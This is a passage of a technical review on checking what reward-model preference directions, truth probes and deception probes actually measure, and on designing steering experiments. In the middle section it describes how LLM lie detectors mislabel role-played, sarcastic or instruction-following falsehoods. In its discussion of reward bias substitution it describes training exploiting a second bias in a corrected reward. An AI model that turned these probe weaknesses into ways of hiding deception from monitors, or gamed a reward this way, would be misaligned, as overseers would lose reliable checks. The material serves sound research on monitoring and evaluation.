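Researchers can also compare how much each part of the model contributes to the reward. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small neural network that processes each token separately. The final activation is the sum of everything these parts add to the residual stream, so projecting each part's output onto the reward head gives its share of the reward. This method, called linear attribution, is exact apart from the normalisation step, but it does not show what would happen if a part had produced a different output.

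Activation patching tests that directly. The researcher runs the reward model on the preferred reply, replaces one part's output with that part's output for the rejected reply, and measures the change in reward. *reward-lens* compares the sizes of the attribution and the patching effect across all 64 parts of each model.

| Pair | Skywork rank correlation | ArmoRM rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
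| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

Attribution did not predict the patching effects. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last layer's MLP had the largest attribution, at 5.60 reward units, while the first layer's MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.31. Early layers supply information to every later layer, so changing them can alter the reward even if they add little to it directly. Patching may exaggerate this contrast because it copies activations by position, and the two replies usually have different words at the same position. Patching the first layer therefore disrupts the text that the rest of the model receives.

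Each correlation covers 64 parts but only one preference pair, so it provides little evidence about how the result varies between replies. Still, a late part that writes strongly along both a length direction and the reward head may reveal a length effect that earlier parts computed, so removing the late part's contribution might not make the score insensitive to length.

### Learning against a bias from 80 examples

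*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) scores replies using a model's activations, without projecting them onto a direction. The method turns labelled examples into questions about whether a reply meets some criterion and runs a frozen model on them. It records the average output of each attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) at the last token, then searches for the heads that work best. To score a new reply, it gives the model the same question about that reply, inserts the stored averages at the selected heads, and uses the probability that the next word is "Yes" as the score.

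The paper tests this score on PreferenceHack, a benchmark with separate sets for length, format and positivity. Each set has 80 training pairs and 920 test pairs, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the reply meant to be rejected in each pair.

| Set | Reply labelled better | Reply labelled worse |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A person's short summary of a Reddit post | A deliberately tedious and repetitive summary |
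| Format | The reply people chose in HH-RLHF | The rejected reply, rewritten as an unhelpful list |
| Positivity | An ordinary answer to an instruction | A flattering rewrite without useful information |

The next table shows the share of pairs in which each method favoured the reply labelled better. The two 7-billion-parameter models are Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. "Judge" means asking a model which reply is better without giving it any examples.

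| Method | Length | Format | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 3.9% | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen judge | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen activation score | 78.4% | 68.3% | 96.7% |
| LLaVA judge | 14.5% | 44.9% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA activation score | 49.2% | 79.9% | 90.1% |

The Qwen judge almost always chose the tedious summary, but its activation score, which used 80 examples, usually favoured the short one. LLaVA's activation score remained at chance for length, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the bias. Empty flattery was easy to reject, even for two of the judges that were given no examples.

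These results show that the score can learn to disfavour a named attribute, but not that it became insensitive to it. In the length set, the shorter reply is meant to be the right answer in both training and testing, so a score that favoured short replies would do very well. It would fail on prompts like those Bu and colleagues identified, where people want the longer reply. A fairer test would train on the same 80 pairs but also evaluate the score on pairs in which the longer reply is better and on equally good replies of different lengths.

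The labels are also only partly based on human preferences. The format set uses replies that people chose, but nobody compared them with the rewritten lists. Short summaries by Reddit users can be vague or leave out important details, so some readers may prefer the tedious version. If so, a few of the judges' "errors" on length would be correct predictions of preference. Having people compare even 100 pairs from each set would show how often the benchmark's labels match human choices.

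### When removing one bias strengthens another

The length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues is their main example of what they call reward bias substitution, in which training exploits a second bias once a developer has removed the first. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning on this reward, which starts from a Skywork reward model's score:

reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

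They trained four models at each of three values of λ. They measured the models' general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on TriviaQA, where models write their own answers. For TriviaQA, the models also stated how confident they were.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reply length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
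| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. TriviaQA accuracy and confidence stayed at about their original levels after training without a penalty, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the harm.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that the length penalty had a harmful side effect than that it made the reward depend more on confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that 0.19 increase came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence during training. They argue that it probably did, because reward models tend to penalise hedging and hedging makes replies longer, so a length penalty gives the model a second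 reason to stop hedging. The experiment used one model, one reward model and one set of prompts. It found no significant change in how often models abandoned an answer when the user questioned it.

Their mathematical example explains why an ordinary test set can miss the problem. Suppose a reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and a developer removes length. Let each attribute have a standard deviation of 1 in the replies the language model writes before training, with all three normally distributed. Training with the corrected reward instead of the original one changes the average of attribute j by

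−ρ_j / β

where ρ_j is the correlation between length and attribute j in those replies, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is 1, length correlates at −0.5 with confidence and at 0.3 with quality, the correction raises average confidence by 0.5 and lowers average quality by 0.3. If the correlation with quality is −0.3 instead, quality rises by 0.3. The developer's test set can be identical in both cases, because these correlations belong to the language model's own replies.

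Using a reward model to select replies can expose failures even without training. Lamparth and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' calibration method to five reward models and had each choose among 64 replies per prompt. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all replies to all prompts. But it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among replies to the same prompt, which are the ones the model chooses between. One small Skywork model switched from favouring longer replies (a correlation of 0.088) to favouring shorter ones (−0.228). The effects on the quality of the chosen replies were mostly small, but one model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

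Fein and colleagues' projection method did better in the same comparison. It moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval prompts. In length-adjusted comparisons, an automated judge preferred the replies chosen with the correction 51.5% to 54.4% of the time for four of the models. For the fifth, the figure was only 46.2%, so the correction made that model's choices worse even though it moved the correlation towards zero.

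Substitution can also begin before any selection or training. If p is a length direction and q is a confidence direction, both with length 1, then projecting p out of a preference direction w changes its sensitivity to confidence:

w′ · q = w · q − (w · p)(p · q)

Suppose w is a unit vector with a cosine of 0.32 with the length direction and 0.26 with the confidence direction, and those two directions have a cosine of −0.3 with each other. Removing the length component from w raises its dot product with the confidence direction from 0.26 to about 0.36. The corrected direction would pass a test for length but respond more to a confident tone than w did.

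A researcher who validates one nuisance at a time could therefore approve a series of corrections that each move the problem to another nuisance. It is safer to list all the nuisances first and measure how the score responds to each of them before and after every correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user in replies produced using the corrected reward, and repeating the test with at least two different starting models. For a preference direction, new raters should also compare replies selected using the original score with those selected using the corrected score. Their choices can reveal a loss of quality caused by an unlisted attribute, although identifying that attribute would take further tests.

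## Spurious correlates in truth and deception probes

A truth probe predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and a deception probe predicts whether the model is being dishonest. Like a preference direction, both can track attributes that only correlate with their target. Researchers have stress-tested these probes more thoroughly than preference directions, partly because they can check the labels. Whether the Earth travels around the Sun doesn't depend on who is asked, so researchers can easily construct cases in which the true answer is a less likely response or goes against an instruction.

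### Role-played falsehoods

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on falsehoods that models produce while playing a role. They wrote prompts for 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once correctly as the default assistant and once incorrectly as a persona.

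On Llama's answers, most of the probes had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore scored both answers again after the same persona prompt. They also built three tests in which the true answer lacks something that usually accompanies truth:

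- **Likelihood:** earlier rounds of a game reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more probable continuation.
- **Persona belief:** the persona privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves the model free to disagree.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

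The table gives AUROCs for Llama. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rate the false answer as more truthful. The first nine rows are earlier probes, including two versions of the one trained on simple facts.

| Contrast in the training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
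| True and false facts, chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
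| "Yes" and "no" to being a helpful AI | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to being deceptive | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Facts plus orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Compliance was the most common confound. Eight of the nine earlier probes usually rated the false answer as more truthful when it followed the formatting rule. The ninth scored 0.96, but it had ranked the original answers backwards, so its high score does not indicate success.

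The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt is the most similar to a preference direction, because preference pairs also share a prompt. Its AUROC barely changed when both answers followed the persona prompt, but fell to only 0.03 on the compliance test. A shared prompt keeps a probe from using differences between prompts, but the probe can still use other differences between replies.

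Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on the chat-format facts plus questions that came with an order to give the wrong answer. The labels still recorded which answer was true. The AUROC rose from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test and from 0.885 to 0.976 with the same persona prompt. The compliance result is unsurprising, because the training data included conflicts between truth and compliance. The persona result is better evidence, because none of the personas appeared in the training data.

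The same training data also produced different confounds in different models. The probe trained on replies to one prompt scored 0.03 for compliance in Llama, 0.99 in Gemma 3 and 0.36 in Gemma 4. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests but only 0.17 with the same persona prompt, so some unidentified confound probably remained. A preference direction could likewise pass tests for length, format and tone and still track something else. Passing in one model is also weak evidence about a direction fitted in another.

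### Sarcasm, recital and translation

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two deception probes on replies that looked deceptive but were not meant to fool anyone. Both probes were trained on Llama 3.3 70B, one using instructions to be honest or dishonest and the other using role-play with an incentive to lie.

The probes wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of replies as deceptive when the model was being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line. The rate was below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, or spoke as a visiting alien. When it answered as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe wrongly flagged 96% of replies and the instruction probe flagged 4%.

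Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false content or deception as a topic, rather than to an intention to deceive. The high rates support this, but the low rates are harder to interpret. In their examples, the translation and the paraphrase include honest comments about the task, and the researchers averaged the scores over the whole reply, which could have diluted the effect of the deceptive line. Their example of an alien's reply correctly names Russia as the largest country, so it contains no falsehood for a probe to detect.

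The two studies also define lying differently. Von Klinski and colleagues count a role-played falsehood as a lie because it contradicts what the default assistant would say. Gupta and colleagues count it as honest because the model isn't trying to mislead the user. If a probe flags a medieval character's false medical claim, that is a correct detection in the first study and a false positive in the second. As with friendliness in a preference score, researchers have to define what they are measuring before they count errors.

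### Perfect aliasing

It is hardest to tell what a probe measures when two labels agree on every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it is supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Do the labels agree? |
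|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

In conversations with allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical labels, so training a probe on either one produces the same probe. Testing it on more allies can't show which one it measures. Testing it on rivals can, because the two labels are opposites there. A probe whose AUROC among rivals is *a* for the secret bit has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

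Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit when tested on rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the secret bit.

This second probe could not have succeeded by adding up information about the speaker and the prescribed answer, because the bit is 1 in the second and fourth rows and 0 in the others, and no weighted sum of the two can separate the rows that way. But it also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it.

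Aliasing leaves it unclear which label a probe follows, but the probe doesn't always follow the wrong one. In two other models, which gave every rival the same answer, ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.97 for the secret bit. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained under different prompts were both 100% accurate on held-out allies, but on the same rivals their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

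Two labels can also nearly always match in ordinary data. A model usually rates its correct answers as correct, so a correctness probe may measure the model's own judgment instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by collecting wrong answers that a model confidently rated correct and right answers that it confidently rated wrong.

Lu fitted a difference-of-means direction to correct and incorrect answers in one subject, either maths or film casts, and tested it on the other subject in four models. In all eight comparisons, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher than right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for this order. Although the labels recorded correctness, the direction tracked the model's judgment when the two conflicted. Lu deliberately selected cases with this conflict, so the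 results do not show how often it occurs in normal use.

Transfer to a new subject doesn't by itself show that a direction is valid, because the same confound may be present there. The preference vector of Gilg and colleagues, fitted to a model's own task choices, also separated true statements from false ones, so it can be hard to tell whether a probe for either evaluation or truth is tracking the other.

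### Logical validity and plausibility

Two attributes can remain hard to separate even if a researcher balances the training data, because the model represents them similarly. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found this with 1,280 syllogisms. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is false. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without reasoning first, it recognised 100% of valid syllogisms with true conclusions but 61% of those with false ones.

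Bertolazzi and colleagues used the difference of class means to find one direction for validity and another for plausibility, which they defined as whether a statement is true in the real world. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the model and prompt. As controls, they compared the validity direction with directions for harmlessness and for whether one word names a broader category than another. Those cosines were between −0.17 and 0.13, so the yes-or-no format of both tasks alone does not explain the similarity.

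The labels may explain some of the similarity. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the syllogisms by the model's verdicts, not by the correct answers, and those verdicts favored plausible conclusions. The accuracies they report imply that about 69% of the syllogisms Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35% of those it called invalid. The difference of means for "validity" would therefore have included some plausibility even if the model represented validity and plausibility separately.

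This is probably not the whole explanation. Letting the models reason first made their verdicts much less biased, but across the ten models tested it did not significantly change the cosines. This also shows that similar directions can lead to different amounts of bias. Among runs with the same style of prompt, though, bias was about 0.056 higher for each 0.1 increase in cosine. Bias here is the average gain in accuracy when plausibility points to the right answer, and it was 0.348 for Qwen2.5-32B without reasoning.

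Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models conflate logical validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises. If useful advice in that text is usually friendly, a model might represent usefulness and friendliness in similar ways. A researcher could then balance friendliness across the preference pairs and still get a direction that responds to it, as Klein found with service and food sentiment.

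### Preference pairs without an answer key

Preference pairs in which the chosen reply is always longer have the same problem as the conversations with allies. Accuracy on similar pairs cannot show whether a direction measures preference or length. The same is true of warmth if the chosen reply is always warmer.

HH-RLHF does not have this problem with length, since the longer reply was the preferred one in only slightly more than half of Kirin's test pairs. The problem is more likely in datasets where someone writes the rejected replies to a specification, such as PreferenceHack's length set, where the better reply is almost always the shorter one.

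Lu's algebra can be adapted to show what happens to a difference of means when the attributes separate. Suppose that being preferred changes a reply's activation by a vector a, and being longer changes it by b. If every chosen reply in the training data is longer, the direction is

w = a + b

When people prefer the shorter reply, the preferred reply's score minus the other reply's score is

(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

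The direction therefore ranks the pair correctly only if preference changes the activation more than length does. If length changes it twice as much, the gap is −3‖a‖² and the longer reply scores higher. The overlap between a and b cancels out, so making the two vectors perpendicular would not help.

The obvious way to check whether a direction tracks preference rather than length is to test it on pairs in which annotators chose the shorter reply, but labelling errors are a much bigger problem here than with facts. Suppose people prefer the longer reply in 97% of pairs, and annotators choose the wrong reply in a random 3%. Annotators then correctly choose the shorter reply in about 2.9% of all pairs and wrongly choose it in another 2.9%. Half the pairs in the test are therefore mislabelled, and a perfect preference direction would be only 50% accurate on the test.

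An answer key would remove such errors from a test of a truth probe. Preference has no answer key, so the researcher has to ask several new people to judge each of these pairs, and some pairs will remain disputed.

If too few conflicting pairs remain, the researcher can write more, much as von Klinski and colleagues added instructions to answer wrongly. For the wine stain, one reply could give the correct steps in a short, neutral style, and the other could give bad advice in a long, friendly one. New raters would confirm which reply they prefer. The researcher could train on some of these pairs and test on others, as long as the training data also includes pairs in which the longer, friendlier reply is better. Otherwise, training could produce a direction that scores replies higher for being short and neutral.

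Pairs of replies that raters consider equally good are also a useful test. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a truth probe should not label a statement true or false if it is neither. Similarly, a preference direction should not consistently score one kind of reply higher when people have no preference. If the longer reply scores higher in most tied pairs, the direction is tracking length or something correlated with it.

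## What steering adds to the evidence

Unlike probing alone, steering can show that a direction affects what a model does. It is weaker evidence about human preference, because researchers make three separate claims about directions and steering mainly supports one of them.

| Claim | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|
| The score predicts human preference | New people's choices between new replies |
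| The model uses the direction | Changes in output when a researcher adds or removes it |
| The direction means preference and nothing else | Edits that change one attribute at a time |

A score can predict preference even if the model never uses the direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a similar mismatch between what probes can read and what affects the answer in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' activations, but replacing those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little information about the count.

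Adding a direction to a model's activations shows that later layers respond to it, but not that they rely on it in ordinary runs. Removing the direction is a better test of reliance. Gilg and colleagues shifted Gemma's own choices by adding a direction, but removing it changed almost none of them. However, removal can understate reliance if the model holds the same information elsewhere.

### Designing a steering experiment

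A researcher who has fitted a fixed direction to human choices could test whether steering along it makes answers to household questions more useful. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, so its design has to draw on studies of other attributes.

The direction's own score is a poor outcome, because adding αw to an activation raises the score automatically:

w · (h + αw) = w · h + α‖w‖²

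Scoring the finished reply in a new run without steering avoids this problem, but that score may still rise without any visible change in the reply. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered models along directions for mathematical concepts and scored the resulting texts this way. At one steering strength, the score moved by 0.21 standard deviations in the intended direction, yet a judge called the steered and unsteered texts the same in 95–98% of comparisons.

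New people should therefore judge the outcome by comparing steered and unsteered replies without knowing which is which. Half should see the steered reply first and half second, so that a habit of picking the first reply cannot be mistaken for an effect of steering. A language model judge should get every pair in both orders.

The researcher should also test several steering strengths. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), stronger steering made replies express the target concept more, but made them less fluent and less relevant to the instruction. In the mathematics study, 94% of the words generated at a high strength were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore". The researcher should fix the strengths in advance or choose them on separate prompts, because reporting only the best of many settings exaggerates the effect.

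Steering with random vectors of the same length as the tested direction shows how much any edit of that size would change the model's output. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a direction for using analogies raised the combined rating of replies from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged. A direction no different from random would have a larger effect than all of 20 random ones about 5% of the time. The definition of "causal" in *Lagged Coupling* (2026) similarly requires an edit to have a larger effect than matched null edits.

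Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to different degrees, so Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions at strengths that changed a model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Among questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for random directions matched in the same way.

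A random direction may have little effect because it doesn't represent any concept in the model. Berg and Kaiser also used vectors for unrelated concepts, such as indoors and outdoors, and checked that most of them changed the model's answers about those concepts. For a preference direction, the most useful comparisons of this kind are directions shown to change the length or tone of the model's answers.

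Finally, the researcher needs separate measures of length, tone and fluency. In creative writing, the analogy direction also lengthened replies from 49 to 57 tokens on average, which alone could make people prefer them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses three screens in a fixed order for a human study of steered replies. Raters judge fluency from the reply alone, then see the instruction and judge whether the reply follows it, and then learn which concept to look for. They cannot change earlier ratings. In a preference study, one group should rate tone and another should rate overall preference, to limit the halo effect.

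The analysis has to include failed replies, because discarding them before asking people for ratings would make steering look better than it was. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) steers models towards longer reasoning and counts failures separately from length, because steering can cause more failures and the failed replies can be unusually long.

### A blind judge of steered replies

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used several of these safeguards with directions for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. They steered each model towards and away from each state, at three strengths, while it replied to 20 user messages. An outside language model saw the two steered replies to each message in random order and picked the one that better expressed the state. Across the 32 combinations of model and state, it picked the positively steered reply with a median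 accuracy of 0.82. Accuracy ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 and was above chance in every case.

This is good evidence that the directions affect how replies sound. It has no bearing on whether people prefer the replies. It also provides no discriminant evidence, because the judge considered only the state the researchers had steered. Replies steered towards happiness might also have sounded more interested or less focused.

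The same study shows why discriminant evidence matters, because steering alone would have made the models' ratings of their own states look much more specific than they were. Martorell and Bianchi asked the models to rate their states from 0 to 9, and steering moved the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. In the two smallest Llama models, four of the eight effects were larger than those of all 20 random directions. But in unsteered conversations, only 9 of the 32 ratings were more closely associated with their own state's direction than with any of the other three. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the happiness rating had a standardised association of 0.77 with the interest direction and 0.10 with the happiness direction.

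Asking for a rating also shifted the directions' scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, as did asking about the length of the previous reply. A researcher who appends "How good is this reply?" before reading the activation may therefore get a very different score from one who reads the activation with no question added.

### Different vectors with the same steering effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering cannot identify a unique direction for an attribute. For a small steering strength α, adding a vector v changes the model's output by approximately

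αJv

where J is a matrix that gives the effect of each activation coordinate on the model's raw score for each possible next token. If another vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

The vectors v and v + v₀ point in different directions but steer the model identically. Adding any other multiple of v₀ to v also leaves the steering unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

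The proof assumes that the output changes smoothly, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the attribute, and that steering has some effect. It also relies on the linear approximation and on the existence of vectors that have no effect on later layers. That last condition is harder to meet than the proof suggests, because J differs between prompts and v₀ must have no effect on any of them. The proof doesn't show that such a vector exists.

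Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate from activations on 200 prompts that most of the activation space has no effect on the output. But 200 activations can span at most 200 of the 4,096 dimensions in their Llama model, so at least 95% of the space would look unused whatever the model did with it. They acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the unused dimensions are the ones later layers ignore.

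They also tested directions for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in a Llama and a Qwen model. For each attribute, they added random perpendicular vectors to the original direction and compared classifier scores for the resulting texts. With ten random vectors per attribute, the average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. With 50 vectors, the averages for sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama were 0.24 to 0.29. On some prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

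These comparisons are informative only if the original vector had a clear effect. In one case, two sentiment vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the texts generated with them differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Vectors this opposed should push sentiment in opposite directions, so both may have had little effect.

Another test added perpendicular vectors as long as the original and measured the change in the raw next-token scores. Each changed the scores by 54% to 105% as much as the original vector had, whereas a vector that later layers ignored would have changed them very little. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that these changes were smaller than the difference between the outputs of the original vector and a random one. They would be smaller even if all directions affected the output equally, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either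 is long. The changes would then be about 0.71 times the difference, and in Qwen they were 0.67 to 0.73 times.

The experiments therefore support a weaker conclusion than the proof: vectors that change the output differently can still look similar to a classifier for one attribute. The algebra nonetheless exposes a problem for preference scores, because two vectors with identical steering effects can give a reply different scores:

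(w + v₀) · h = w · h + v₀ · h

Suppose an activation has one coordinate for quality, which later layers use, and one for length, which they ignore. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the same steering effect. But if a reply gets two units longer but no better, its score on the first direction stays the same and its score on the second rises by 2. No steering experiment at that layer could reveal this difference, though editing the reply's length would.

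### Parts of a direction that affect only the score

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a less extreme version of this problem in a direction for truth. When they told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively, removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of its "True" or "False" answers. They then tested parts of the direction using a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned vectors called features. The table shows the effect of removing 16 features at a time.

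| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the truth score |
|---|---|---|
| Most closely aligned with the truth direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Aligned with it and influential on the answer | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most closely aligned with the direction had the larger effect on the score but the smaller effect on the answers. A direction can therefore pass a steering test because of one part while much of its score comes from another. The two effects were not split this way in every selection, since the sixteen features chosen for their actual contribution to the score had the largest effect on it, at 0.40, and also changed 17.6% of the answers.

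The changed answers were not generally more truthful either. In one test, removing the features that were both aligned and influential changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The main experiment covered one model and one layer, so the mismatch between the features' influence on answers and their effect on honesty may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

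### When steering favours the wrong answer

The effect of a fixed vector can also depend on which answer was more probable before steering. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built vectors for Gemma-3-4B by averaging the activation differences between correct and wrong answers, then tested them on questions about social bias and safety. When the correct answer was initially more probable, steering increased its probability more than that of the wrong answer, but when the wrong answer was initially more probable, the same vector favoured the wrong answer.

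Yu and colleagues call the set of all continuations that lead to one answer its "basin", and the total probability of those continuations the basin's mass. They propose that directions for correctness or safety often track this mass, so adding the direction strengthens whichever answer the model is already most likely to give. This would look like steering towards correctness on any set of questions where the model is usually right.

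Their probing results support this account. They trained some probes on pairs in which the correct answer was the more probable one, and others on pairs in which it was the less probable one. The labels marked the correct answer in both cases. The first kind of probe beat a simple probability baseline in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, while the second fell below it in all 12. Probes trained only on wrong answers, to identify which was more probable, still picked the correct answer to 70–83% of new science questions, compared with 50–65% for the baseline.

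The steering reversal comes from one model and two multiple-choice datasets, and it concerns relative changes in probability, which do not necessarily change the final answer. But a preference direction could easily have the same problem, because people often prefer replies that a well-trained model is likely to write. Researchers should test the direction on pairs in which people chose the reply to which the model assigned a lower probability. If the more probable reply usually scores higher in those pairs, successful steering elsewhere may only have reinforced the model's existing tendencies.

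### The best direction for scoring may steer poorly

Sadeghi and Becker also compared directions from a family that runs from the linear discriminant to the difference of class means:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes, Σ is the within-class covariance, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for variation within each class, while a very large λ gives the difference of means. In the earlier example with quality and length, the direction moves from (0.98, 0.20) to (0.78, 0.62) as λ increases.

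In tests of truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the best direction for probing was closer to the discriminant than the best direction for steering in all six combinations of concept and model. Repeating the test at ten layers gave the same result in 59 of 60 combinations. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means when their side effects were equally large.

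A probe can predict truthfulness more accurately by correcting for noise, but adding that correction to an activation need not increase truthfulness.

The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probes steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. When the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The exact best steering direction is therefore uncertain, but it still differed from the best probing direction.

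The difference of means might steer better because it includes everything that usually accompanies preferred replies, such as extra length. But in the quality and length example, it ranked a longer reply above a better one. This is a reason not to choose a preference score by its steering effect. A researcher who wants both a score and a steering vector should fit and validate them separately.

### Unreliable effects on individual prompts

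Steering that works on average can still fail on many individual questions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested 36 datasets of two-choice questions about assistant behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun averaged 250 activation differences to make a steering vector for Llama 2-7B-Chat, then tested it on 500 other questions. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets.

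Steering was more reliable when the activation differences pointed in similar directions and when the two classes were well separated along the average difference. Braun also tried seven types of training prompt, with different combinations of instructions, examples and filled-in answers. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but were similarly effective on average, and none clearly made steering reliable.

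If the same pattern holds for human preference, steering is likely to be unreliable. Kirin's direction ranked 61.5% of pairs correctly, so 38.5% of the activation differences pointed the wrong way along it. This prediction is tentative because Braun tested one older model on multiple-choice answers. Still, a preference study should report how many replies became worse as well as the average change.

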